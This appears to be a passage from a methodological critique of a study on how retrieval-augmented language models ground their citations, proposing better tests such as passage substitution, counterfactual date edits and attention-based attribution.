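Gemma's zero doesn't support this conclusion. According to a footnote, Gemma's citations were suppressed on the 100 examples, and its Citation-F1 there was 0.000 for stages 3 and 4. Gemma had no markers to lose, so the share is zero divided by zero. Its Citation-F1 on the full test set was 0.903, so 100 ordinary test examples are very unlikely to all lack citations by chance. It seems more likely that the software prompted Gemma differently for this analysis, and the same difference could have affected the other decoder-only models.

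Mistral did produce citations, and it kept producing them when the passages were removed. This could be a habit of writing "[1]", in which case its citations were independent of the passages. But LLaMA, the third decoder-only model, lost 72% of its citation markers at stage 3 and 63% at stage 4, so only one of the three models shows the claimed pattern.

Other decoder-only models do use their passages. In experiments by Abbas and colleagues, five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model repeated the old value in only 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases that could be decided, and followed the altered passages in the rest. These models had not gone through Pandya's training, which might have damaged grounding in Mistral, but they show that a decoder-only architecture doesn't prevent grounding.

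### Measurements that would repair the design

The first fix is to use teacher forcing to score every checkpoint on the same reference answers, so that a bare "[1]" is no longer compared with a full sentence. This would also give XL a real score at stage 2, where it wrote no answers of its own. Its loss on reference answers at that stage was 1.642, lower than Base's 1.916 and Large's 1.776, so it could still process answers it was given.

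The attention analysis should report the step that chooses the citation number separately from the steps that write the content. For each, it should compare the cited passage with the uncited passages in the same prompt, with separate results for English and Hindi. Using a model with a Hindi vocabulary, such as the multilingual mT5, would make the Hindi results meaningful. Multiplying each attention weight by the length of its value vector would reduce the influence of attention sinks. *Scaling Down, LiTting Up* (2023) already uses this product to rank passages with encoder-decoder models.

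The removal test has to cover stage 2 and keep the number in place. Following van Dort and Heuss, researchers could replace the passage with an irrelevant one of the same length. They could also move the passage to third position and check whether the marker moves with it. Replacing an uncited passage would show how many markers disappear after any disturbance.

Testing the content requires changing a fact in the passage, such as 1889 to 1892, and seeing whether the date in the answer changes. Abbas and colleagues at first left the original value in passage titles, which roughly doubled the number of answers that appeared to come from memory. Qwen2.5-7B also kept the old date more often when the change was larger, in 16.3% of cases when the new date was more than a century away, compared with 4.6% when it was two to five years away.

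These results would make it unnecessary to compare nine checkpoints, because each example within a single checkpoint would have both an attention score and a measured effect of changing the passage. A few hundred examples would show whether the score predicts the effect. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) does this for language models by learning how much weight to give each head's attention when predicting the effect of removing a source. Its predictions are comparable to those of a method that needs much more computation because it removes sources separately for every example, but they miss effects that depend on several tokens together. Repeating the training from several random starting points would show whether a difference between two stages is larger than the difference between two runs.
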